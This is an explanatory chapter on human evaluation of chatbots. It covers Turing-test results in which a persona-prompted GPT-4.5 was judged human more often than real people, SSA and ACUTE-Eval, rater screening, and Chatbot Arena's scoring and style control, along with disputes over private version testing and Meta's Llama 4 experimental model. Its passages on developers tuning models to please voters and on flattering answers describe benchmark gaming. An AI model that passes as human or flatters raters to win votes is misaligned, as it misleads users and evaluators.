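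More specific questions worked better. Colby and Hilf asked another 400 psychiatrists to rate the replies on twelve qualities, such as fear, delusions and failure to understand language. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on six of these, including failure to understand, and lower on delusions. The random version also scored higher than the patients on failure to understand, thought disorder and bizarreness, with PARRY in between. Colby and Hilf concluded from these ratings that PARRY was better than the random version and that they needed to improve its understanding of language.

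### Being mistaken for a person

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Interrogators chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. The program's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, and would be 50% if interrogators guessed at random.

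GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, won 73% of its games when its prompt described a character to play, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Without the character, it won 36%. Jones and Bergen also included the 1960s chatbot ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak system, and it won 23% of its games. The psychiatrists in Colby and Hilf's study failed a similar check because they couldn't pick out the random version of PARRY.

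The character was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. The prompt also told the model that it didn't have "expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend to. This made it seem more human, but someone who wants help with a tax form would be better off with the version without the character. Both versions used the same model, so the difference between 73% and 36% reflects a change in its manner rather than its ability.

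In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not directly measure intelligence. The results are useful to someone worried about impostors online, but someone choosing an assistant needs a different test.

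The result also depends on who takes part. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with students and then with the online participants. GPT-4.5 with the character won 69% of games against students and 76% online. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, won 45% against students and 65% online with the same character. Students may have had an advantage because they could ask each other about campus life.

Other recent tests are hard to compare with this one. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the program for a person. It used the older GPT-4, so the longer conversations may not explain the difference. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and people still sometimes took models for humans. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs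 of Jones and Bergen's conversations to test automated judges, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Removing a chatbot's name is often not enough to hide its identity. If one system answers instantly and the other takes ten seconds to type, raters can learn to tell them apart. Jones and Bergen therefore delayed each message from a program by about one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character of the message, 0.03 seconds per character of the message it answered, and a short random pause. A 30-character reply to a 50-character message would take about 12 seconds. Someone who uses an assistant every day may also recognise its layout or favourite phrases. An evaluator can check for this by asking raters at the end to guess which system they saw.

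How much to hide from raters depends on the purpose of the test. Raters in a Turing test mustn't know whether they are talking to a person, but raters comparing two chatbots can know that both are chatbots, as long as they don't know which is which. Adiwardana and colleagues told Meena's testers that they would be talking to an experimental chatbot, so that they would concentrate on the quality of its replies instead of trying to work out whether it was human.

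The order matters because raters may favour one position. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but 60% of raters who see no difference choose the conversation on the left. If the evaluator always puts chatbot A on the left, chatbot A will win by 60 to 40. Choosing the side at random for each rater brings the expected result back to 50–50. An evaluator can test the set-up by showing conversations from the same chatbot on both sides. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) did this for three of the questions in *ACUTE-EVAL* and got results close to 50–50.

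When raters score several systems in a row, the first one they see influences the scores they give the rest. If every rater starts with a poor chatbot, the next one looks better by comparison. Shuffling the order for each rater spreads this effect over all the systems.

### Two labels for every reply

Adiwardana and colleagues wanted questions that paid online workers could answer quickly. For each reply, a worker first decided whether it made sense in the conversation. Anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong counted as not sensible. If the reply made sense, the worker then decided whether it was specific. After someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. The score is the average of the two percentages, called the sensibleness and specificity average,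 or SSA:

$$\text{SSA}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\%\,\text{sensible}+\%\,\text{specific}\right).$$

To show why they needed the second label, specificity, the researchers built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers rated 70% of its replies sensible. DialoGPT, a real chatbot from Microsoft, scored 62%, so the simple bot would have won on sensibleness alone. But none of the simple bot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. SSA, the average of the two percentages, was therefore 35% for the simple bot and 51% for DialoGPT.

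Meena's SSA of 79% and people's 86% come from about 100 conversations each. People's replies were sensible 97% of the time but specific only 75% of the time. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the workers who chatted with Meena labelled its replies themselves, while five people outside the conversation voted on each human message. The human conversations were also between volunteers at Google who knew they were talking to a person. People who know they are talking to a chatbot sometimes say odd things to test it, which makes it harder for the chatbot to reply well.

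Workers often disagreed about the labels. In a separate test with fixed conversations, five workers labelled each reply, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. The formula for alpha is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Workers disagreed about sensibleness 24% of the time. An alpha of 0.42 implies that they would have disagreed about 41% of the time by chance, since 1 − 0.24/0.41 is roughly 0.42. For specificity, they disagreed 34% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance. When Adiwardana and colleagues repeated the live test seven times on one version of Meena, its SSA still had a standard deviation of only one percentage point. But if workers disagree because they understand "specific" differently, another group of workers could produce a different average.

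### Live or fixed conversations

In a static test, the evaluator prepares conversation openings and asks each system for the next message. In a live test, people talk to the system about whatever they like. Static tests put every system in the same situation and let the evaluator compare replies directly, but they can't show how a system handles a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies. For their static test, Adiwardana and colleagues prepared 1,477 openings of one to three turns, some taken from the questions that Vinyals and Le had put to their chatbot.

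Cleverbot's SSA was 44% in the static test and 56% in the live one. Adiwardana and colleagues suspected that it could steer live conversations towards topics it knew, and that its score gained from the greetings and goodbyes that made up much of these short chats. Both tests were useful because the static one alone would have underestimated how well Cleverbot did in conversation, and the live one alone might not have revealed any steering towards easy topics.

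Live tests also reveal faults that take time to develop. In about a third of conversations, the basic version of Meena began repeating itself towards the end. In one, it kept telling the user that it would love to go to Japan, even when the user accused it of lying. A test that stops after three turns would have missed this. Adding a rule that blocked such repetitions raised Meena's live SSA from 74% to 79%.

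Live conversations cost more, and each chatbot has different ones. If one chatbot gets talkative users and the other gets users who give one-word replies, the difference in ratings partly reflects the users. Assigning people to chatbots at random prevents systematic differences between the two groups.

### Comparing whole conversations

In ACUTE-Eval, Li and colleagues' method, a rater sees two complete conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person. The people's messages are in grey so that the rater concentrates on the chatbots. The rater must then choose one of the two chatbots in answer to a single question, such as which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time.

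Li and colleagues asked raters to compare two whole conversations, a method designed to avoid two common problems. Raters who compare single replies, as the four judges did for Vinyals and Le, can't notice when a chatbot repeats itself over a conversation. Raters who score conversations from 1 to 5 use the scale differently, so a 4 from a generous rater may mean the same as a 3 from a strict one. Comparing two conversations directly avoids this second problem because raters don't have to assign scores.

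Li and colleagues also tested the wording of their questions. For each wording, about 20 raters compared a person with a weak chatbot, and the researchers measured how many gave the more popular answer. Agreement was 86.7% when raters were told to suppose that one speaker was interesting and one boring, and then asked which was more interesting. It fell to 69.6% when they were asked which speaker was "more boring to talk to". In their later experiments, the researchers used the wordings that produced the most agreement.

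Wording can clearly matter, but this is weak evidence for the particular words Li and colleagues chose. With about 20 raters each, a gap of 17 points could easily be chance. All the raters for a given task judged the same pair of conversations, hand-picked by the researchers, so the best wording for that pair might not be the best for others. High agreement also doesn't prove that raters understood the question as intended, because they would agree just as well if they all took "more human" to mean "makes more spelling mistakes".

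### BlenderBot against Meena

ACUTE-Eval needs only logs, so Roller and colleagues could compare BlenderBot with Meena even though they couldn't run Meena. Raters preferred BlenderBot by 75% to 25% on engagingness, measured by asking which speaker they would rather have a long conversation with, and by 65% to 35% when asked which sounded more human.

Roller and colleagues criticised how Google had collected its conversations. They wrote that the testers were employees who knew which chatbot they were talking to, citing greetings such as "Hi Meena!" in the logs. Adiwardana and colleagues instead describe Meena's testers as paid online workers, and mention company volunteers only for other systems and for the human conversations. In both accounts, the testers knew they were talking to a chatbot. The greetings are also a problem for Roller and colleagues' own comparison, because a rater who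 reads "Hi Meena!" can guess which speaker is Google's chatbot.

A minimum reply length accounted for BlenderBot's lead. Roller and colleagues had forced its replies to be at least 20 tokens long, and they averaged 21, compared with 10 for Meena. Without the minimum, the same model's replies averaged 9.5 tokens, and it tied Meena 50–50 on engagingness and trailed slightly, 46–54, on sounding human. Raters may have had good reason to prefer the longer replies, which contained more to respond to. But a reader who knew only the 75–25 result might credit BlenderBot's training for an advantage that disappeared when its replies got shorter.

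Roller and colleagues then compared BlenderBot's conversations with the ones between Google's volunteers. Raters preferred the humans by only 51% to 49%, but the researchers warned that their chatbot was nowhere near as close to human conversation as this suggests. The chats had as few as 14 turns, started with "Hi!" and rarely went beyond getting to know each other. The researchers found it fairly easy to provoke factual errors, but few appeared in the workers' conversations. BlenderBot also couldn't remember anything from one conversation to the next.

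In a small follow-up, BlenderBot's developers collected 100 conversations that were twice as long and compared the second halves with the shorter chats. They found no significant difference, so the experiment didn't confirm that the chats had been too short to reveal the faults. A version of BlenderBot trained to avoid stock phrases provides better evidence that ratings can miss faults. It used "do you have" 60 times in its log instead of 110, but raters, who judged each conversation separately, didn't find it more engaging.

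The result of a comparison with people also depends on which people are used. When Roller and colleagues replaced the Google volunteers with paid strangers, raters preferred BlenderBot by 56% to 44%, although the difference could have been due to chance. The Google volunteers may have had more to talk about because they worked at the same company.

Meena lost to the Google volunteers by 28% to 72% in the same kind of comparison, though its SSA was only seven points below theirs. Both results can be right, because a small difference in each reply can add up over a conversation, and a speaker can be sensible and specific without being someone people want to talk to. Meena's developer and its competitors could each quote whichever result suited them.

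### No method is best for every comparison

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five rating methods on the same chatbots. They compared the standard BlenderBot with a version without the minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version not trained on conversation data. Depending on the method, raters chose between two replies at every turn, chose between two whole conversations, compared conversations that each chatbot had held with itself, labelled each reply of a single chatbot, or scored a single chatbot's whole conversation from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the standard version won when the question was which chatbot raters preferred.

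| Standard BlenderBot against | Choose a reply each turn | Choose a conversation | Label each reply | Score the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Version without conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Raters noticed the difference in length much more when they saw the two chatbots side by side. The version without conversation training often gave replies that didn't fit, which was most obvious to people who saw a better reply next to it in the middle of a conversation. Differences between the large and small versions were slight under every method. Someone comparing BlenderBot with the smaller version could have reported a small loss or a 60% win, depending on the method.

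Smith and colleagues expected the standard BlenderBot to be the best version, so they treated a method as better if it gave that version a larger win. This test is reasonable when the other version's replies often make no sense. It is less convincing when the versions differ in reply length, because a side-by-side display may exaggerate a difference that users would hardly notice when talking to one chatbot. They also chose a way of counting turns that would bring out the differences. In the comparison that gave 93%, raters chose the standard version in 80% of individual turns. The higher figure came from leaving out the first turn and counting which version won more turns in each conversation.

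When raters choose a reply at every turn, the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, so both chatbots continue from a mixture of their own and the other's messages. This can also make the conversation inconsistent even when neither chatbot contradicts itself, for example if one says it has a dog and the other says it has never had a pet.

A single score at the end of a conversation depends more on the last few replies than on the earlier ones. Smith and colleagues found that raters' labels for later turns were more closely related to their final scores. Scores also varied a lot from day to day, perhaps because different workers were available, so the researchers tested all four chatbots at the same time. If a developer scores a new chatbot this week and compares it with last month's scores for the old one, the difference may be due to the raters.

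### Counting specific faults

A developer can't tell from an overall preference what to fix. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, in which raters answer yes-or-no questions about what each reply does. The original 16 labels include self-contradiction, factual errors, ignoring what the user just said and responding appropriately to someone's feelings. Students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns each with four chatbots, and professional raters judged the conversations using ABC-Eval and three more familiar methods.

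Raters found that 15% to 20% of replies conflicted with common sense and about 10% ignored the user. About 5% contained a contradiction or needless repetition. If mistakes are independent, a chatbot that makes a mistake in 5% of its replies will make at least one mistake in 54% of conversations with 15 replies (1 − 0.95¹⁵). A developer can work on each of these problems and count again after changing the chatbot.

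Raters agreed more on most of these labels than on scores or comparisons, probably because it is easier to decide whether a reply contradicts an earlier one than whether a conversation deserves a 3 or a 4 for consistency. The labels also better predicted how much the students had liked their conversations. Failures of common sense and empathy were among the best predictors, while the use of facts predicted little. These results come from students who were chatting for a small payment, and someone asking about medicine might care much more about facts.

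The four methods can be compared by how many significant differences they found between pairs of chatbots, out of a possible 48 (eight qualities for each of six pairs). Scoring every reply from 1 to 5 found 26, scoring whole conversations found 18, and comparing conversations side by side found only 6. Li and colleagues recommended comparisons partly because scores so often failed to separate systems, but these results suggest that comparisons are not always more sensitive. The results may differ from theirs because raters in this study could answer "neither" and there were only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots.

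Rating a conversation with ABC-Eval's final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes for scoring the conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues suggest using the quicker overall score to measure general quality and adding the labels that matter for a particular chatbot. An evaluator who does this should choose the labels before seeing the results.

### Choosing and screening raters

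Many online workers are paid by the task, so they gain by finishing quickly, and some click at random. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) used a deliberately bad chatbot to screen out such workers. Each worker talked to five ordinary chatbots and to one that gave random replies with some words replaced by unrelated text. Without knowing which was which, the worker rated each conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting." Ji and colleagues kept only workers who rated the bad chatbot significantly lower than the others.

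Many evaluators instead include a conversation they know to be good and remove workers who give it a low score. But a worker who gives everything a high score passes this check. Ji and colleagues' test catches this worker, and it doesn't require anyone to agree with the researchers about which ordinary chatbot is best. In their first run, 69.5% of workers passed, compared with 56.0% in a repeat with the same instructions. Some workers who failed may have been careful but given too few ratings for a significant result.

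They also corrected for strict and generous raters. If rater r gives a score x, and that rater's scores have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the standardised score is

$$z=\frac{x-m_r}{s_r}.$$

Suppose a strict rater gives two chatbots 30 and 50, and a generous one gives them 70 and 90. Both raters' standardised scores are −1 and 1, so the correction preserves their agreement about which chatbot is better. The correction works only if raters see a similar mix of chatbots. If one rater happens to get all the good ones, it lowers their scores as though the rater had been generous.

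When Ji and colleagues repeated the whole experiment, the ten chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.969 with those from the first run, although individual raters often disagreed. This shows that the method gives nearly the same result twice, but not that the result is right. A consistent preference for chatty replies among the workers, for example, would skew both runs in the same way. Some of the chatbots were also quite simple, and it is easier to rank systems consistently when they differ widely in quality.

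Screening raters can reintroduce hand-picking, because an evaluator can try several rules for removing raters and keep the one under which the new chatbot wins. The evaluator should set the rule in advance and report how many raters were removed. Li and colleagues, for example, removed anyone who preferred a weak chatbot to a person in their first comparison and anyone who never gave a reason for a choice. They also limited how many comparisons each person could make, so that a few busy workers couldn't decide the outcome.

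Careful raters can still disagree because they come from different groups. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) had four groups judge conversations from the ABC-Eval study: the students who had held the conversations, other students, professional raters and chatbot developers. Alpha between the first group of students and the professionals was only 0.23 for overall conversation quality. Across all the qualities rated, agreement between two groups rarely exceeded 0.5.

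Low agreement on single conversations matters less if the groups still reach the same verdict on the chatbots. The students and professionals found similar differences between the chatbots when they scored conversations from 1 to 5. Their verdicts varied more when they compared conversations side by side. The developers differed most from everyone else and tended to see larger differences between chatbots. There were only three developers, so this may reflect their personal tastes. Still, developers have reason not to rely on their own ratings to predict what the public will think, even if they don't know which chatbot is theirs.

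Whether raters should judge their own conversations depends on the quality being rated. Someone who took part knows whether a reply was helpful or felt cold. For consistency, the two groups whose ratings were most alike were both made up of outsiders, and Finch and colleagues suggest that people outside a conversation can judge such qualities more objectively.

### When raters miss the difference

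The chatbots in these studies of rating methods date from 2021 or earlier and made mistakes that anyone could see. Current assistants answer most everyday requests well, so averaging over all requests can easily make the differences between them look small. If two assistants do equally well on 90% of requests and A is clearly better on the other 10%, raters who have to choose will prefer A only 55% of the time. Allowing ties would make the result clearer, because A would win 10% of comparisons and tie the rest. The evaluator can also test more of the difficult requests, as long as they weight those requests by how often users make them when calculating the final figure.

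Factual accuracy is harder to judge, because a rater who doesn't know the answer may choose the reply that sounds better. Suppose that chatbot A is wrong 20% of the time and chatbot B 5% of the time, but raters notice only a quarter of the errors. When a rater notices an error in just one of the two replies, they choose the other. Otherwise, 55% choose A for its style. A then wins by 53 to 47, despite being wrong four times as often. If the raters noticed every error, B would win by 54 to 46. Adding more raters of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

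Blinding can't prevent this, because the raters respond to the text itself. The evaluator can give them sources and enough time to check each claim, hire raters who know the subject, or compare the answers with those of experts, as Munnangi and Savage did. The evaluator can also ask about accuracy separately from preference, ideally using different raters, so that a pleasant style can't make up for a wrong answer.

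## Public voting between unnamed models

In a blind study, the evaluator still recruits the raters and decides what they read. On Arena, a free website, anyone can type any request and vote on the answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Developers often quote its rankings when they launch a model.

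*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors compare language models in "battles". A visitor types a prompt, the site sends it to two models, and their answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both models first. The options are that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Because a visitor could break the blinding by asking a model who made it, Arena discards conversations that mention names such as GPT or Anthropic.

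### From votes to scores

Counting how often each model wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score R and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, the formula is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%, of votes. If A leads by 20 points, it should win 1/(1 + 0.891), or 53%, so people should still prefer the lower-rated chatbot almost half the time.

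A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The formula can also compare models that were never paired in a battle. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C in 76% of votes. This works only if the battles involve similar prompts, since A's wins over B on programming questions are weak evidence of how A would do against C on poems.

The basic formula does not account for ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, explain that Arena counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. If model A won 40 battles against model B, lost 20 and tied 40, Arena would treat the result as 60 to 40, a lead of 70 points for A. Arena's founders also suggested leaving out ties, which would make the result 40 to 20, a lead of 120 points.

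A score becomes more precise with more votes. For a model that faces opponents of equal strength, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 5 points after about 4,800. When two models have 3,000 votes each, the standard error of the gap between them is about 9 points, so a 20-point lead is probably real, but a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

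### What public voting fixes

The developer of a chatbot on Arena doesn't write the prompts, choose the voters or decide which battles count, and losses count as much as wins. Because the models are unnamed, voters can't favour a famous company unless they recognise its model's style. Voters compare two answers instead of scoring each one, so they don't have to agree on what a score of 4 out of 5 means.

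*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports asking visitors for comparisons. It analysed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. Visitors comparing the same two models became more likely over time to say that both answers were bad. Such votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

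Chen and colleagues found the same rise among people who voted repeatedly, so newcomers with higher standards can't be the whole explanation. The data included labels for each prompt, such as its language and difficulty, but not the prompts themselves, so people may also have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed. Whatever the cause, a developer who asked users every month whether a chatbot was good would have seen its ratings fall even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

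### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters choose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so the votes provide little evidence of whether a chatbot contradicts itself or loses track in longer ones.

The mix of topics can change how large the gap between two models appears. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a language model compare the answers of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. On the Elo scale, these are leads of nearly 590 points and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic give only rough figures, but an overall score clearly depends on how many visitors ask about each topic.

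That mix also changes over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. By spring 2025, 205 of 243 public models were getting almost no battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked before it was retired. In their simulation, retiring one of four models halfway through, while the prompts were changing, altered the order of the other three.

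### Length, formatting and style control

Voters tend to like long answers with headings, lists and bold type, so a developer can gain points by changing how its answers look. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, complains that Arena's ranking can be "gamed by bolding more aggressively".

In August 2024 Arena introduced a correction called style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

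$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B+w\,x)/400}}.$$

Here x measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and w is the value of that extra length in points. Headings, lists and bold type each get a similar term. The computer estimates the weights and the scores together from the votes. It can separate the weights from the scores because even a wordy model sometimes gives the shorter answer.

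Suppose model A wins 64% of its battles against model B, which is a 100-point lead, and usually writes much longer answers. Across all the models on the site, an answer that much longer wins 58% of the time when the models are otherwise equal, which is equivalent to a 56-point lead. Style control would reduce A's lead to 44 points, so A should win 56% of votes if both models wrote at the same length.

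Style control can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, and style control would then take away points the model deserved. It also adjusts only for the features someone chose to measure, so a model that flatters users in short, plain paragraphs keeps all the points it gains that way.

### Votes on claims that nobody checked

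Visitors don't have to check an answer before voting. To find out how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students rejudge 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a much weaker model, Llama-2-13B, without knowing which model was which. The students looked up the facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. One student agreed with the original voters 73% of the time and the other 78%, and the students agreed with each other 90% of the time.

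Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They consider the votes good enough to use, and the voters did pick the right winner overall. But the voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo in only 81% of the battles, compared with 89% and 87% for the students. On the Elo scale, 81% is a lead of about 250 points and 89% is a lead of about 370. Careless voting made the better model's lead look smaller here, and it could put the less accurate of two closely matched models ahead.

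In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that considers the factual accuracy of answers as well as people's preferences, which suggests that votes alone hadn't dealt with the problem.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can still choose its best model on Arena, even though it can't choose its best conversations. Singh and colleagues found that companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names and then published the score of only one. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this in the paper.

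The researchers combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. These records left out the private tests, so from January to March 2025 they collected about 5,800 more battles from the site, asking the unnamed models who had trained them. They identified ten private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. The counts are approximate because models' answers to this question are sometimes wrong.

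The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 versions and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points.

LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. The two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error. LMArena calculated that someone who tested 50 versions, with 3,000 votes, would gain only about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

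A separate technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls the gain from 50 identical versions "negligible". It objects that the simulation merely drew numbers from a bell curve and took the highest, so the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose for the curve. It also argues that the simulation confused luck in the voting with real differences between versions, and that finding the truly best version "is part of a benchmark's job".

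### How much does the best of 20 gain?

The expected value of the best of several draws shows that the two sides were partly answering different questions. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If 20 versions are identical and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average.

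If the versions differ and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 5²), or 20.6 points, and the best of 20 versions scores 38 points above the average. True differences account for 400/425 of the variance, and so for about 36 of the 38 points.

| Versions tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Real part of that gain |
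|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 20 | 9 | 38 | 36 |
| 50 | 11 | 46 | 44 |

Arena is right that luck alone adds little. Its figure of 11 points for 50 versions matches the table, and the simulated gain of 50 points does depend on the assumption that true scores vary by about 27 points. In its replies, Arena disputes a larger gain of 100 points, which still appears in one summary in the paper. Nine points would raise a model's share of the vote from 50% to 51.3%, a difference too small for users to notice.

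Nine points can still matter on a crowded leaderboard, as the experiment with the identical model shows better than the simulation does. The model's two scores differed by 17 points, or only about 1.1 standard errors. This is ordinary noise, as Arena said, but it was enough to move the model past four competitors. A few points of luck can help a company announce a higher place than its rival, even though they don't benefit its users.

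When the versions differ, the chosen one really is better at winning votes. A developer that tests only one version can't make this choice, so a company that tests 20 can overtake one whose typical model is stronger. Someone choosing a chatbot might not mind, provided the winning version is the one on offer and it won votes for qualities they want.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Both conditions were in doubt when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place, but its announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" that was not the version people could download. Singh and colleagues cite the case as a reason to doubt that a model on the leaderboard is the one its developer offers to the public.

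Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Arena also said that Meta should have been clearer about having customised the model to please voters, and announced that Arena would tighten its own rules. When Arena added the downloadable version to the ranking, that version ranked around 32nd.

The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but applying them to a different model was a mistake. A reader who sees an Arena score in an announcement should check that the model name on the leaderboard exactly matches the version on sale.

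### Learning from the voters

A developer whose model takes part in a battle can also see the visitor's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all this data and Google 19.2%, partly because Arena showed their models more often. Arena objected that the paper put the share for open models at only 8.8%, while Arena put it at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open models and another 29.7% to models that people can download under more restrictive licences, for a total of 38.6%.

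Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data in the training mix. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, these versions beat a comparison model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On a general knowledge test, the two versions trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without.

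Arena replied that a language model had judged these answers, so the experiment didn't measure human votes. That is a good reason not to expect the same gain on the live site, but the experiment does show that a model can, without gaining any knowledge, get much better at answering the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write. Old prompts help with this partly because some recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

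### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues found that deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap the models in first and second place, both versions of GPT-4. Instead of testing every possible pair of votes, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated all the scores.

Both votes were upsets in which the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large effect because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. The formula predicts that a model 300 points ahead of its opponent will win 85% of the time. A win pulls its score up with a force of 0.15 and a loss pulls it down with a force of 0.85, so it takes nearly six wins to offset one loss.

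The result means that Arena's top two models were practically tied, not that its ranking is meaningless. Deleting two random votes would almost never change anything, and no two votes could move the model in 43rd place to the top. Huang and colleagues could also change the top team in a set of 109,892 NBA games by removing 17. To change the top model in MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes. They attribute this larger share to the questions and the experts, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which leaves less room for a close race.

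Arena can avoid declaring a winner between models with close scores by taking margins of error into account. In Chiang and colleagues' method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own, so several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues found that deleting a small number of votes could still change some of these rankings, for example by moving another model into a tie with a sole leader.

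Someone trying to manipulate the ranking would be more likely to add votes than delete them. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred false votes, among 1.7 million, were enough to change the top of the ranking. They also cite other researchers who could tell which model had written an answer, which would let an attacker vote for a favourite even though the names are hidden. Arena limits how many votes can come from one internet address and looks for suspicious voting patterns, but a patient attacker may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary visitor.

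### Promised changes

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version that a developer tests, and to limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Arena didn't agree to either request in its reply, but it promised to state that every developer may test several versions, to mark retired models, and to label some scores as "provisional". The label would apply if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and stay until the published model had received 2,000 new votes.

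New votes shrink the error that luck adds to a score, but they don't remove it if the old votes still count. Suppose a developer tests 20 identical versions with 3,000 votes each and publishes the one with the highest score, which is 12 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the old ones still make up 60% of the total, and the score is about 7 points too high. Arena could remove this error by calculating the published score from the new votes alone, just as researchers test a finished model on held-out data. The score would be less precise at first, with a standard error of nearly 8 points after 2,000 votes.

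### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' votes. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

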